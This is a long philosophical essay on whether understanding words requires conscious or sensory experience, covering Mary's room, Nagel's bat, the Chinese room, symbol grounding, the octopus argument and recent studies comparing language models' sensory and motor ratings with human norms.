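Conee's other example is Martha, who is very good at visualising a shade between two shades she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it lies midway between burgundy and fire red. She could now imagine it but has not, so Conee says she has the ability without yet knowing what cherry red looks like. Whether or not this defeats Lewis, Martha is an important exception to the idea that words cannot convey what an experience is like. A single sentence lets her imagine a new colour because she has already seen the shades on either side of it, and it would not help Mary, who has seen neither.

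In *Imagining, Recognizing and Discriminating*, Bence Nanay tries to repair Lewis's view by proposing that Mary gains the ability to distinguish having or imagining one experience from having or imagining any other. This seems to fit the person staring at green, who can distinguish it from red without being able to imagine either colour. It still leaves open Jackson's question of whether Mary has found something out.

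Brian Loar and many other physicalists accept that Mary learns something when she first sees red, but say that she learns an old fact in a new way. Someone can believe that Mark Twain was a writer and doubt that Samuel Clemens was, although the same fact about one man makes both claims true. Similarly, Mary already knew that tomatoes cause experiences of red, but she thought about those experiences using a scientific concept. Once she has seen red, she can think about the same experience using a phenomenal concept, which a person normally gets only by having the experience. For Loar, this is a concept we use to recognise the experience when we have it.

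If this is right, Mary did not fully understand "red" in her room, because she lacked one of the concepts that other people use the word to express. Loar then has to explain how the two concepts can pick out the same thing without her noticing. Ordinary pairs of names usually involve two properties, as Venus is both a bright object in the morning sky and one in the evening sky. If Mary's phenomenal concept picks out red experiences through an extra property, that property might be the non-physical one Jackson was looking for. Loar says that the concept picks them out directly, without any such property, but critics doubt that this explains how vividly present the experience is to someone thinking about it.

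Conee argues that Mary gains acquaintance, which is neither knowledge of facts nor a skill. Someone may know every street and building in a city from maps without having been there. Similarly, Mary knew all the facts about red experiences, including when other people have them, before she had one herself. Conee can therefore say that she understood "red" before she was acquainted with what it stands for. In *What Acquaintance Teaches*, Grzankowski and Tye link acquaintance more closely with knowledge. They hold that Mary knows what it is like to see red only if her knowledge about the experience is connected in the right way with her acquaintance with it.

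Daniel Dennett thinks people underestimate what Mary could do with complete physical knowledge. He imagines that her captors try to trick her by showing her a blue banana as her first coloured object. Most people expect her to take it for yellow. Dennett says she would notice at once that it was the wrong colour, because she already knows everything about how colours affect people. If he is right, she understands "red" before her release about as well as anyone does, and can even recognise red the first time she sees it. De Sá Pereira (2016) argues in *In Defense of type-A Materialism* that she discovers nothing on her release and gains only a new non-conceptual way of representing colour.

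Dennett is right that nobody has much idea what complete physical knowledge would be like. But when Mary sees the banana and thinks "so this is blue", she seems to have gained something even if she names the colour correctly. MM's difficulty telling red from green after her eye surgery makes it doubtful that a real Mary would see colours normally on her first day. We can stipulate that she does, but then the thought experiment no longer describes what would happen to an actual person.

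### Seeing red and finding red things

The German philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin separated two things that happen to Mary at once: seeing colours and learning which colour is which. Her character Marianna also grows up without colour, but before she sees the outside world she moves to a room with coloured furniture and abstract paintings. She sees red, blue, green and yellow there, but doesn't find out which is which. Shown four coloured slides, she may wonder which matches the sky, and may even guess the red one.

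Marianna has experienced red but cannot apply the word. Mary, before her release, is in nearly the opposite position. Ripe and green tomatoes both look grey to her, but she could sort them with an instrument that measures reflected light. She has excellent inferential competence and, with the instrument, some referential competence. Neither requires knowing what red looks like.

### Whether Mary already has the concept

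Like most people, Mary can also defer to others. Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, argues that this is enough to give her the concept they use when they think about experiences of red. Michael Tye, who had earlier defended phenomenal concepts, made a similar argument that year. Ball compares Mary with Burge's patient, who has the concept of arthritis even though he is wrong about where it occurs. He distinguishes a concept from a conception, which is the set of beliefs a person associates with the concept. Mary's conception of red lacks the images and memories that other people have, but Ball says it does not follow that her concept is different.

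He offers three reasons. First, Mary and her friends outside can agree that ripe tomatoes typically cause experiences of red, and it would be strange if they only seemed to agree because each meant something different. Second, after her release she can truly say that she used to wonder what seeing red was like and now knows, which suggests that she already had the concept while she was wondering. Third, if the tomato gave her a new concept, she would suddenly learn a huge number of new things with it, including that what it is like to see red is not a number, yet this would hardly surprise her.

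A defender of phenomenal concepts could say that public words cannot express them. Perhaps tomatoes look to one person the way the sky looks to another, though both call tomatoes "red". Ball replies that people can coin words for such concepts. Ned Block, for example, uses the letter Q for the way a particular pain felt to him. Someone who has never been in pain can learn the word from him and come to believe that Q is painful.

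Alter grants that Mary may possess the concept by deference, but says that she gains mastery of it when she sees colour, meaning that she no longer has to rely on others. In *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, Ball replies that this does not rescue the knowledge argument.

Alter's distinction is useful even if Ball is right about the argument. Burge's patient defers to his doctor, who knows more facts about arthritis. Everyone defers to Mary about which kinds of light look red, but she has to defer to anyone who has seen red about how they look. She has mastered "red" if mastery means knowing the facts, but not if it includes knowing what red looks like. Ball and Alter can agree about everything she can do in her room and still disagree about which kind of mastery counts as understanding the word. Ball has the better case that she has the concept, because otherwise it is hard to say what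 she was wondering about before she saw red.

### Nagel's bat

Mary has human eyes and can leave her room. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, chose a case in which the listener cannot get the missing sense. Most bats find their way by sonar, making high-pitched shrieks and detecting the echoes. Nagel wants to know what this is like for the bat. He can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic, but says this tells him only what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat.

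Nagel allows that we can form a rough idea of what a bat's experience is like. We know that sonar gives a bat three-dimensional perception of what is in front of it, and we believe that bats feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger. But he thinks we cannot grasp the particular character of these experiences, and that some facts about them cannot be stated in any human language. To grasp what someone else's experience is like, we must be similar enough to take up their point of view, though this is a matter of degree. Some blind people detect objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and Nagel suggests that someone who knew what this was like might have a rough idea of what a bat's sonar is like.

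Nagel compares our position with that of a Martian scientist who has no understanding of vision. The Martian could learn everything about lightning as a physical event but, he says, could never understand the human concept of lightning. Ball's argument counts against that last claim. If the Martian learned English and deferred to human speakers, it could have the concept without knowing what a flash looks like.

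Jackson concluded that physicalism was false, whereas Nagel thought only that nobody yet understood how it could be true. At the end of his essay, Nagel proposed an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences, at least in part, to beings who cannot have them. He suggested trying to explain sight to someone blind from birth. He expected the explanation to "reach a blank wall eventually", and thought it was of little use to say, for example, that red is like the sound of a trumpet. But he hoped that the structure of experience would be easier to convey.

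The colour circle is a small example of such a structure. Several of Marmor's blind students knew where orange and green belong on it, and Churchland's imagined lecturer could teach Mary how far yellow is from blue. But this would not tell the students or Mary what the colours look like. We may be able to learn much more than this about bats' experience. In *Objective bat phenomenology*, Nagel objects to the claim that he thought we could know nothing about it, and writes that later research on bats has produced just the kind of results he had in mind. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, the essay reissued with a new preface, Nagel (2024) also rejects the reading that consciousness is beyond science altogether.

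### Which claims about understanding Mary supports

Jackson's story best supports a narrow version of the claim that understanding requires conscious experience. On this version, people ordinarily cannot learn what it is like to see red from propositions alone unless, like Martha, they have had similar experiences. But Mary has heard sounds, felt pain and seen shades of grey, so her case doesn't show whether a listener with no conscious experience at all could understand words.

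Even the narrow claim needs a qualification. According to Ball, Tye once allowed that surgery or a miracle might give someone a phenomenal concept without the experience, and the opponent Lewis imagines in his postscript concedes something similar about the taste of Vegemite. If they are right, Mary needs her brain to be in the state that seeing red normally produces. Lectures do not put it in that state, but something other than seeing red might.

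Mary's case counts heavily against the claim that a concept requires the sense through which people usually perceive its objects. She can think, wonder and reason about red, and find red things with an instrument, without having seen it. But because Mary has a human brain, her case can't show whether the listener's machinery must resemble a human's. Nagel's bat example bears on that question. Nagel gives a good reason to think that some similarity is necessary for knowing what another creature's experience is like, but his Martian can learn about lightning without being similar to us.

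Most words also depend much less on a single experience than "red" does. Mary could have watched hundreds of cats on her television and learned to tell them from foxes, and she could even have had a black-and-white cat in her room.

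## A reader who has only text

Mary could watch a cat in her room, hear it purr and stroke it. A reader who has only text can do none of these things, even with every sentence ever written about cats. Philosophers and computer scientists have imagined several such readers to argue that text alone cannot give words their meaning. People often cite these arguments together, but the arguments differ on what the reader lacks, and so on what would help.

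### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story never says so. Schank's programs could give similar answers because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants, and some researchers concluded that the programs understood the stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that no program could understand anything merely by running.

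Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. People outside give him a second batch and then a third, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. Unknown to him, these people call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and what he hands back answers. Eventually, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle says he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that a computer following the same rules doesn't understand Chinese either, since he has done everything it does.

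The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the man, the rulebook and the scrap paper may understand Chinese together. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and even work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. If someone says that the man now contains a second system that does understand Chinese, Searle replies that this system would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

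This answer is weaker than it looks, because Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle what the process he carries out can do. Someone could memorise a chess program as rules for changing rows of digits, and could beat a strong player by following them without knowing that the digits had anything to do with chess. This person would have nothing to say about bishops, yet the process in their head would be choosing good moves for bishops. Searle could say that choosing good moves is not the same as understanding chess, but he would need a separate argument for that.

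A room of the necessary size is also hard to judge. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contains 175 billion adjustable numbers and uses nearly all of them to produce each word or piece of a word. At one multiplication a second, Searle would need about 5,500 years for each piece. His argument doesn't depend on speed, but it does depend on our confidence that nothing in the system would understand, and few people can have a reliable intuition about such a system.

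*Machines of Meaning* (2024) sides with the systems reply and holds that understanding depends on how a symbol user is embedded in the world, and not necessarily on how it works inside. The robot reply similarly proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera to see with and arms and legs to act with. Searle notes that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot and argues that its sensors supply "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only following rules.

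Others suggested a program that imitates every nerve cell firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each connection in the brain. He thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. According to *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019), he later extended the argument to neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. He imagined a "Chinese gym" full of people handling symbols, in which neither the people nor the gym would learn what the symbols mean.

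Searle thinks that some machines can understand, since people are machines, and that Martians with brains made of different stuff might understand things too. He compares the question of whether they could to asking whether a chemical other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But he thinks that anything that understands must have causal powers equal to those of a brain, and that running a program doesn't provide them. He says little about what these powers are, which makes it hard to check whether a particular machine has them.

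His argument would therefore apply equally to a program that processed pictures or controlled a body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the argument's wider target as functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of.

### Harnad's Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) drew the narrower lesson from the Chinese room that a computer's symbols, like those in a book, have meaning only because people interpret them. He asked how a system could have symbols whose meaning did not depend on an outside interpreter.

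Harnad's example is a person who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. He considers this difficult if Chinese is to be the person's second language. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar, but they already have a first language and know a good deal about the world. Harnad thinks the task is impossible if Chinese is to be the person's *first* language, and he says that a program with only symbols is in the same position as this first-language learner.

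A dictionary of six English words is enough to show the problem. "Tom" and "queen" are breeders' words for male and female cats.

```
male: not female
female: not male
cat: a tom or a queen
tom: a male cat
queen: a female cat
feline: like a cat
```

A learner who knows none of these words and looks up "feline" has to look up "cat" next, then "tom" and "queen", which both lead back to "cat". They also lead to "male" and "female", which lead only to each other. The same happens in larger dictionaries, because a dictionary defines each of a finite number of words with others, so anyone who keeps looking words up must eventually return to one they have already seen.

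Now suppose somebody shows the learner cats and other animals, correcting mistakes until the learner can recognise a cat. The learner now understands "feline" and knows that toms and queens are the two sorts of cat, but not which is which. If the learner then finds out in a similar way what "male" applies to, the definitions supply the rest. Female means not male, a tom is a male cat and a queen is a female cat. Grounding two words has made all six intelligible. "Cat" and "female" would have worked equally well, but no single word would be enough, because the definitions of "male" and "female" mention only each other.

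In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) worked out how many words in each of four real dictionaries a learner would need to ground. They drew an arrow from each word to every word it helps define. They then removed words that define nothing, such as "feline" in the example, and repeated this until every remaining word helped define another. Among those words, they searched for the smallest set whose removal would break every loop of definitions. No known fast method always finds such a set. The researchers found exact answers for the two smaller dictionaries, but only near-optimal ones for the larger two after several days of computing.

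| Dictionary | Words analysed | Words left after the removals | Smallest grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 (approximate) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 (approximate) |

So a learner who already understood between 1.3 and 1.5 per cent of the words could in principle learn the rest from definitions. Each dictionary has a vast number of different sets of this size that would work. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for people with a limited vocabulary, and their editors meant to define everything with about 2,000 common words. The researchers found that the editors hadn't kept to this list, although a few hundred well-chosen words would have been enough.

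These figures depend on some generous simplifications. The team used only the first meaning of each word, so "queen" probably meant a monarch. They ignored grammar and took for granted small words such as "not" and "or", without which the six definitions above would be useless. They also set aside words for new sensations, such as the colour ochre, which they think a learner must experience first-hand. A word can count as defined even if the learner couldn't apply it. Someone might understand every word in a dictionary's entry for "beech" and still be unable to tell a beech from an elm.

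Even so, the results help explain how people born blind can know so much about things they have never seen, because they have grounded far more than a few hundred words through their other senses. A reader with only text has grounded no words, so by Harnad's argument a larger dictionary would not help.

Harnad's original solution was to connect some symbols to the senses. To tell two horses apart, he suggested, a system needs an internal copy of the shapes they project onto its sensors. To recognise something as a horse, it needs a detector for the features that distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and everything else it might confuse them with. He thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning these features. The word "horse" would then name whatever the detector picks out, and the system could learn further words from definitions of the form "An X is a Y that is Z".

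Harnad has not changed his mind about text. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he tells ChatGPT during a long conversation that it lacks direct grounding and does not understand. But he admits that its performance surprised him and that nobody can fully explain it. He suspects that language has regularities that become useful only in enormous quantities of text. In a 2026 blog post, *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, he says that language models "cheat" by using crib notes taken from countless people whose own words are grounded.

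Harnad also requires feeling, which is easy to confuse with his first requirement, grounding. He thinks it feels like something to understand "the cat is on the mat", and that language models feel nothing. In the 2026 post, he says he is as confident of this as he is that people do feel, and that his confidence comes from empathy. A robot might meet the grounding requirement, but he says nobody can explain how or why a system that does everything a person does should feel anything.

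*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) restates the original problem and applies it to text, which it describes as no more grounded than any other system of symbols. That claim is right about a single dictionary, but less obviously right about all the text on the internet, which records what people did with things as well as how they defined them.

### The octopus on the cable

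Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied this kind of argument to language models. They use "form" for the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker might intend to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. The intention concerns something outside language, like the window in "Open the window!" A model trained only to predict text has access to form but not to intentions, so they conclude that it cannot learn which intentions go with which expressions.

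In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how B will answer A. It also notices that some words occur in similar contexts. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

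Bender and Koller think the octopus might get away with this during small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it could not build the catapult even if it had the materials. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A wrote about ropes and nails. A may accept this answer, but only because she assumes that its writer meant something by it.

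Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus now fails, because the task requires mapping words accurately to real things. They tried a similar plea for help on GPT-2, a language model of the time, which generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

The bear example is a poor test of the octopus's supposed inability to match words to things, because A can see the sticks and do any matching herself. She needs only words from the octopus, perhaps advice to sharpen the longest stick and keep it pointed at the bear, and giving that advice takes inferential competence. The octopus probably fails because the islanders' small talk contained too little about bears. A model trained on thousands of accounts of animal attacks is much better placed to help, and a present-day chatbot can usually offer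 more useful advice than GPT-2 did. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that such chatbots have often learned from images and human ratings as well as from text.

Two of Bender and Koller's other examples are better tests. In one, a model is trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two, and then has to report how many dogs are jumping in a new photograph. In the other, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but not on the results of running it, and then has to produce a program's output. Bender and Koller agree that these tests seem unfair and say that this is the point, because the training data leaves out what the model would need.

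Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should produce from a particular input. They accept that a model could learn some of the meaning of Java from these tests, but say that its developer would first have to equip it to identify and interpret them. That step seems unnecessary. A test that add(3, 4) equals 7 is also text, and a model that can work out the sum will predict the 7 better. Training would therefore favour such a model, even if no one had told it what a unit test was.

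Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, make this objection more generally. People can develop a theory of gravity by measuring how the Moon moves, because gravity causes that movement. Similarly, human thought produced the text that language models read, so text may reveal something about how thoughts are related. They also mention a mathematical result showing that observers can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a complicated moving system from a single changing measurement of it. So it is hard to tell in advance how much a learner could recover from text.

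Bender and Koller themselves call the islanders' messages a "projection" of what A and B meant, so the disagreement is about how much of that meaning a learner can recover from the messages. They reject the argument that a huge amount of text would be enough, because people constantly have new things to communicate and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This objection works only against an octopus that does nothing but memorise, and a few pages earlier they describe theirs as learning general patterns.

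They also compare language models with children, who don't learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who choose to watch German television, for example, don't pick up German from it. Children seem to learn words best when they and an adult are attending to the same thing and both know it. This is good evidence about how children learn, but it doesn't show that every learner needs a shared object of attention, since a language model reads far more words than a child hears.

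Translation is an awkward case for Bender and Koller. By 2020, researchers had built systems that learned to translate between two languages from separate collections of text, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller say that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they would infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That may be true, but someone who responds to every success this way can no longer use failures such as the bear as evidence.

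### Meaning as a role among concepts

The octopus argument assumes that a word gets its meaning from its connection to something outside language. Piantadosi and Hill reject this, noting that there is no object to point at for "justice" and that people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends less on actual stamps than one might expect. A stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, and intelligent ants might use a smell as a stamp. Something is a stamp, roughly, if you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. On this view, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" comes mainly from its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery.

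They borrow another example from the philosopher Ned Block, the physics equation f = ma (force equals mass times acceleration). The equation helps fix the meaning of each term by relating it to the other two, though it does not define any of them by itself. Most people who use the equation can think about mass without being able to say what mass ultimately is.

The theory therefore requires the listener to have internal states that are related to one another in the right way, but not to have senses or a body. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers can't tell whether a model has meanings from its design or training data alone, and have to examine how its internal states are related. They don't claim that models have everything people have. They treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters more for some concepts than for others. In their view, the octopus is like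 a person who doesn't know that water is H₂O. It lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including what coconuts look like, but may have other parts.

This account works well for "stamp" and "justice", but it has difficulty with "coconut". Putnam's double on Twin Earth connects "elm" with the same other words as Putnam does, yet refers to beeches. So a word's relations to other words can't fully determine what it refers to. Some versions of the theory give the world a larger role. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories that explain meaning by inference need some interaction with the world to ground it. For instance, a speaker who sees a cat and says "this is a cat" connects what they perceive with everything that follows from the sentence.

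It also matters which relations a model has learned. Much of the evidence Piantadosi and Hill cite is about similarity, such as whether a model places words close together when people judge them similar. But someone who knew only that "cat" is close in meaning to "dog" wouldn't know that no cat is a dog. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that conceptual role theories have traditionally required more, including sensitivity to what follows from what and to how concepts combine. A model that met this standard would have a good deal of inferential competence, which may be most of what people have for a word like "justice".

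### Words that bring a history with them

Another defence of text accepts that meaning requires reference but denies that each speaker has to establish it through their own senses. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine ants at a picnic whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A friend, Luke, texts the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false, because Kurt Gödel, not Peano, proved it.

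Luke had never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano before reading the same false sentence in a short article. He has no experience of Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is wrong. He is still talking about Peano, because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If his belief determined whom he meant, he would be talking about Gödel. A language model that learned the name from the same article would have a word with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore argue that whether the model refers to Peano depends on whether it belongs to the community. They leave that question open, but they think the way chatbots talk with people is some reason to say that it does.

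This is a strong reply to the claim that a model receives nothing but empty shapes, since Luke's article was also just marks on a screen, but those marks had a history. However, it requires very little of the listener. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that a similar causal history can give meaning even to the output of a very simple program that chooses each word by looking up which words followed the previous few in a collection of text. It compares such output to that of a photocopier, which doesn't understand the letters it copies. Mandelkern and Linzen likewise distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the *model* refers to anything by using them. New names are also a puzzle, because a model that coins a name for something nobody has named before can't have inherited the name's reference from earlier speakers.

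If deference lets Burge's patient share his doctor's concept of arthritis, perhaps it also lets a chatbot share our concepts, rather than only refer to the same things. Consider a medical chatbot that asks about a user's symptoms and recommends what to do. It has never had skin, but it has to keep track of whether the user has a rash, and if it gets this wrong, its advice will probably be wrong too. It can also defer to the user. If it calls a line of marker pen on somebody's arm a tattoo and the user corrects it, it can change how it uses the word. The chatbot would then have the concept of a tattoo in much the same way that Putnam had the concept of an elm.

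On this account, a language model that only continues text has no such concepts, because its success depends on which words come next, not on the state of anyone's skin. The distinction is now harder to draw because companies usually train a model first to predict text and then to help people.

This second stage of training is central to a related argument by Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023). In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they find that researchers use "grounding" in five senses, including a link between words and the systems for sensing and moving, and the understanding that two people build up in conversation. They argue that the problem about language models concerns *referential* grounding, that is, whether the model's internal states are about things in the world.

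In their view, an internal state has this kind of grounding if it has the right causal and historical relations to what it is about. They think that training on human feedback can supply these relations. In this training, people rate a model's answers, and a program adjusts the model so that its answers get better ratings. If people reward true answers about cats, the training favours internal states that carry correct information about cats, as well as about which words tend to follow "cat".

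This is plausible when the raters know the facts. But people can also reward an answer for being confident and well written, and training would then favour whatever makes an answer sound true. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude only that such grounding is possible for some models, and they say they are not addressing whether these models understand anything.

### Adding a camera or a body

Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only on text. They say that a model could learn meaning from photographs or from records of people interacting, to the extent that this data reflects what speakers intended. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to a model trained on captioned pictures, though this doesn't show that such a model understands its captions.

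Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that referential grounding requires neither images nor a body, and that neither guarantees it. A model that learns to match photographs with captions, for example, may learn only which images tend to go with which words.

Harnad's position is harder to classify because his requirements for grounding have grown. A network that recognises horses in photographs and calls them "horse" comes quite close to the feature detector he proposed in 1990. But he now says that a grounded system must be able to do everything a person can do with the things its words refer to, and keep doing so for a lifetime. Naming a horse in a picture would fall well short of this, since the system would also have to be able to groom the horse and get out of its way.

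Harnad also disagrees with Searle about robots. He accepts the Chinese room as an argument against a system that only exchanges text, because Searle could memorise the rulebook and carry out every step of the program himself. But he points out that seeing and moving are not just steps in a program. When Searle sits inside the robot, the camera and motors still perform some of its functions, and he can't take these over by memorising rules. Searle's failure to understand therefore doesn't show that the whole robot fails to understand.

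This seems right, although it gives us no positive reason to think that the robot understands. Searle could insist that the camera's input still reaches the program as meaningless symbols. But the electrical signals that the eyes send to the brain don't look like a cat either. He would have to say that the brain has causal powers that give its signals meaning, and that a computer lacks them. His argument against the robot would then depend on those powers, and the room would add little to it.

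Specialists have been as divided as the philosophers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. It also describes the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's proposal that researchers examine whether a model's internal representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. Piantadosi and Hill could accept the result as evidence either way, but Searle could not, because he holds that no fact about a program's structure could be enough to show that it understands.

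## Language models tested on how things look, feel and move

Piantadosi and Hill argue that whether a language model has meanings depends on how its internal states relate to one another. Researchers can measure these relations, and many have done so by comparing models with people. Comparisons about how things look, feel and move should be the hardest for a text-only model, because it has never seen or handled anything.

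A language model has a vector for each word or piece of a word, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. When the training text contains "The cat curled up on the rug and began to purr", the training program changes the vector for "cat", among other numbers, to make the model slightly more likely to predict "purr". Many other sentences about cats change it further. Because cats and dogs both curl up on rugs, chase things and visit the vet, their vectors end up much closer to each other than either is to the vector for "invoice". As the model processes a sentence, it also combines each vector with information from the words before it, so "cat" leads to different numbers in "she stroked the cat" and "he was one cool cat".

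### Comparing similarities

Researchers can't compare these numbers directly with a person's concept of a cat, because the two have no parts in common. Representational similarity analysis instead compares which things a person and a model treat as alike.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, give the example of pasta, noodles and roses. Pasta and roses both have a noticeable smell, but people think pasta is more like noodles because of its taste and appearance. Suppose that a person and two models rate each word from 0 to 5 for smell and then for taste. These ratings are invented:

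| Word | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 3, 5 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Noodles | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| Roses | 5, 0 | 3, 0 | 5, 0 |

The next step is to work out how far apart each pair of words is. For the person, pasta and roses differ by 2 for smell and 5 for taste, so the distance between them is √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4. The other distances work in the same way:

| Pair | Person | Model A | Model B |
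|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta and noodles | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Noodles and roses | 4.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Pasta and roses | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Finally, the researcher ranks the distances in each column from smallest to largest and correlates the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed. With three distances, the formula is 1 − 6S/24, where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Model A puts the pairs in the same order as the person, so S is 0 and the correlation is 1. Model B's ranks differ from the person's by 1, 1 and 2, so S is 6 and the correlation is −0.5.

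Yet Model B gave the same rating as the person five times out of six, and Model A did so only once. The method ignores a general tendency to give low ratings, but it penalises mistakenly giving pasta and roses similar ratings. A single mistake matters much less in a longer list, since 58 words make 1,653 pairs.

### Rating the senses and the body

Qihui Xu and colleagues took their human data from two large collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated English words for qualities such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine something is. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience things through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five body parts, such as the hands or the torso. About 4,442 words appear in both collections. Unlike most of the Glasgow questions, the Lancaster questions are about sensorimotor features,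 meaning aspects of a concept tied to the senses or bodily action.

The team put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. All four models are now old, and the OpenAI ratings date from mid-2023. For each feature, the researchers tested whether a model's ratings resembled one person's ratings as closely as another person's did. They found no reliable shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for non-sensorimotor features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily action. All six such results for the senses and bodily action came from GPT-4.

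The results of the similarity analysis are less regular. For the two OpenAI models, the average correlation with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for non-sensorimotor features, but about 0.21 lower for bodily action. For the two Google models, it was about 0.24 lower for the senses, and no lower for action than for the senses. The researchers suggest that people may seldom describe movements in words, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. People write about kicking and climbing, but they have little reason to mention how their torso moves.

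Newer models have mostly closed the gap with people on sensory ratings. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, touch, emotion and self-motion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best overall. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.87, the correlation between two separate groups of people. On the five sensory scales, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.84 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.89.

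They did much worse on self-motion, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.58 and Gemini 3 Flash only 0.19. Larger models were not reliably better at it. From the smallest to the largest version of Google's Gemma 3, the motion score rose only from 0.49 to 0.61, while the sensory score rose from −0.09 to 0.70. In the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model did slightly worse on motion. This test has only one scale for movement, so it is a narrower check than the Lancaster questions, but its results are consistent with the older ones.

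### Listing what comes to mind

Chlapanis and colleagues also gave the same 21 models a task that, unlike a rating question, didn't specify which feature to consider. They presented 293 abstract nouns and asked for the first four properties or situations that came to mind. The example in the instructions is "hug, friends, joy, sun" for "sympathy". A hug is something people can sense, friends are social, joy is an inner state, and the sun is only a loose association.

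Another model sorted the answers into these four categories, and checking its sorting against human sorting made little difference to the results. The researchers then calculated the share of answers in each category for each noun. If people mostly named bodily sensations for one noun and social situations for another, a model that grounds the words as people do should do the same.

None of the models came close to the estimated ceiling of 0.97 for correlation with people. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged about 0.38, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. Inner states and emotions made up about a third of people's answers but 13.5 per cent of GPT-5.4's. Loose verbal associations made up 26 per cent of people's answers and 45 per cent of GPT-5.4's. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better.

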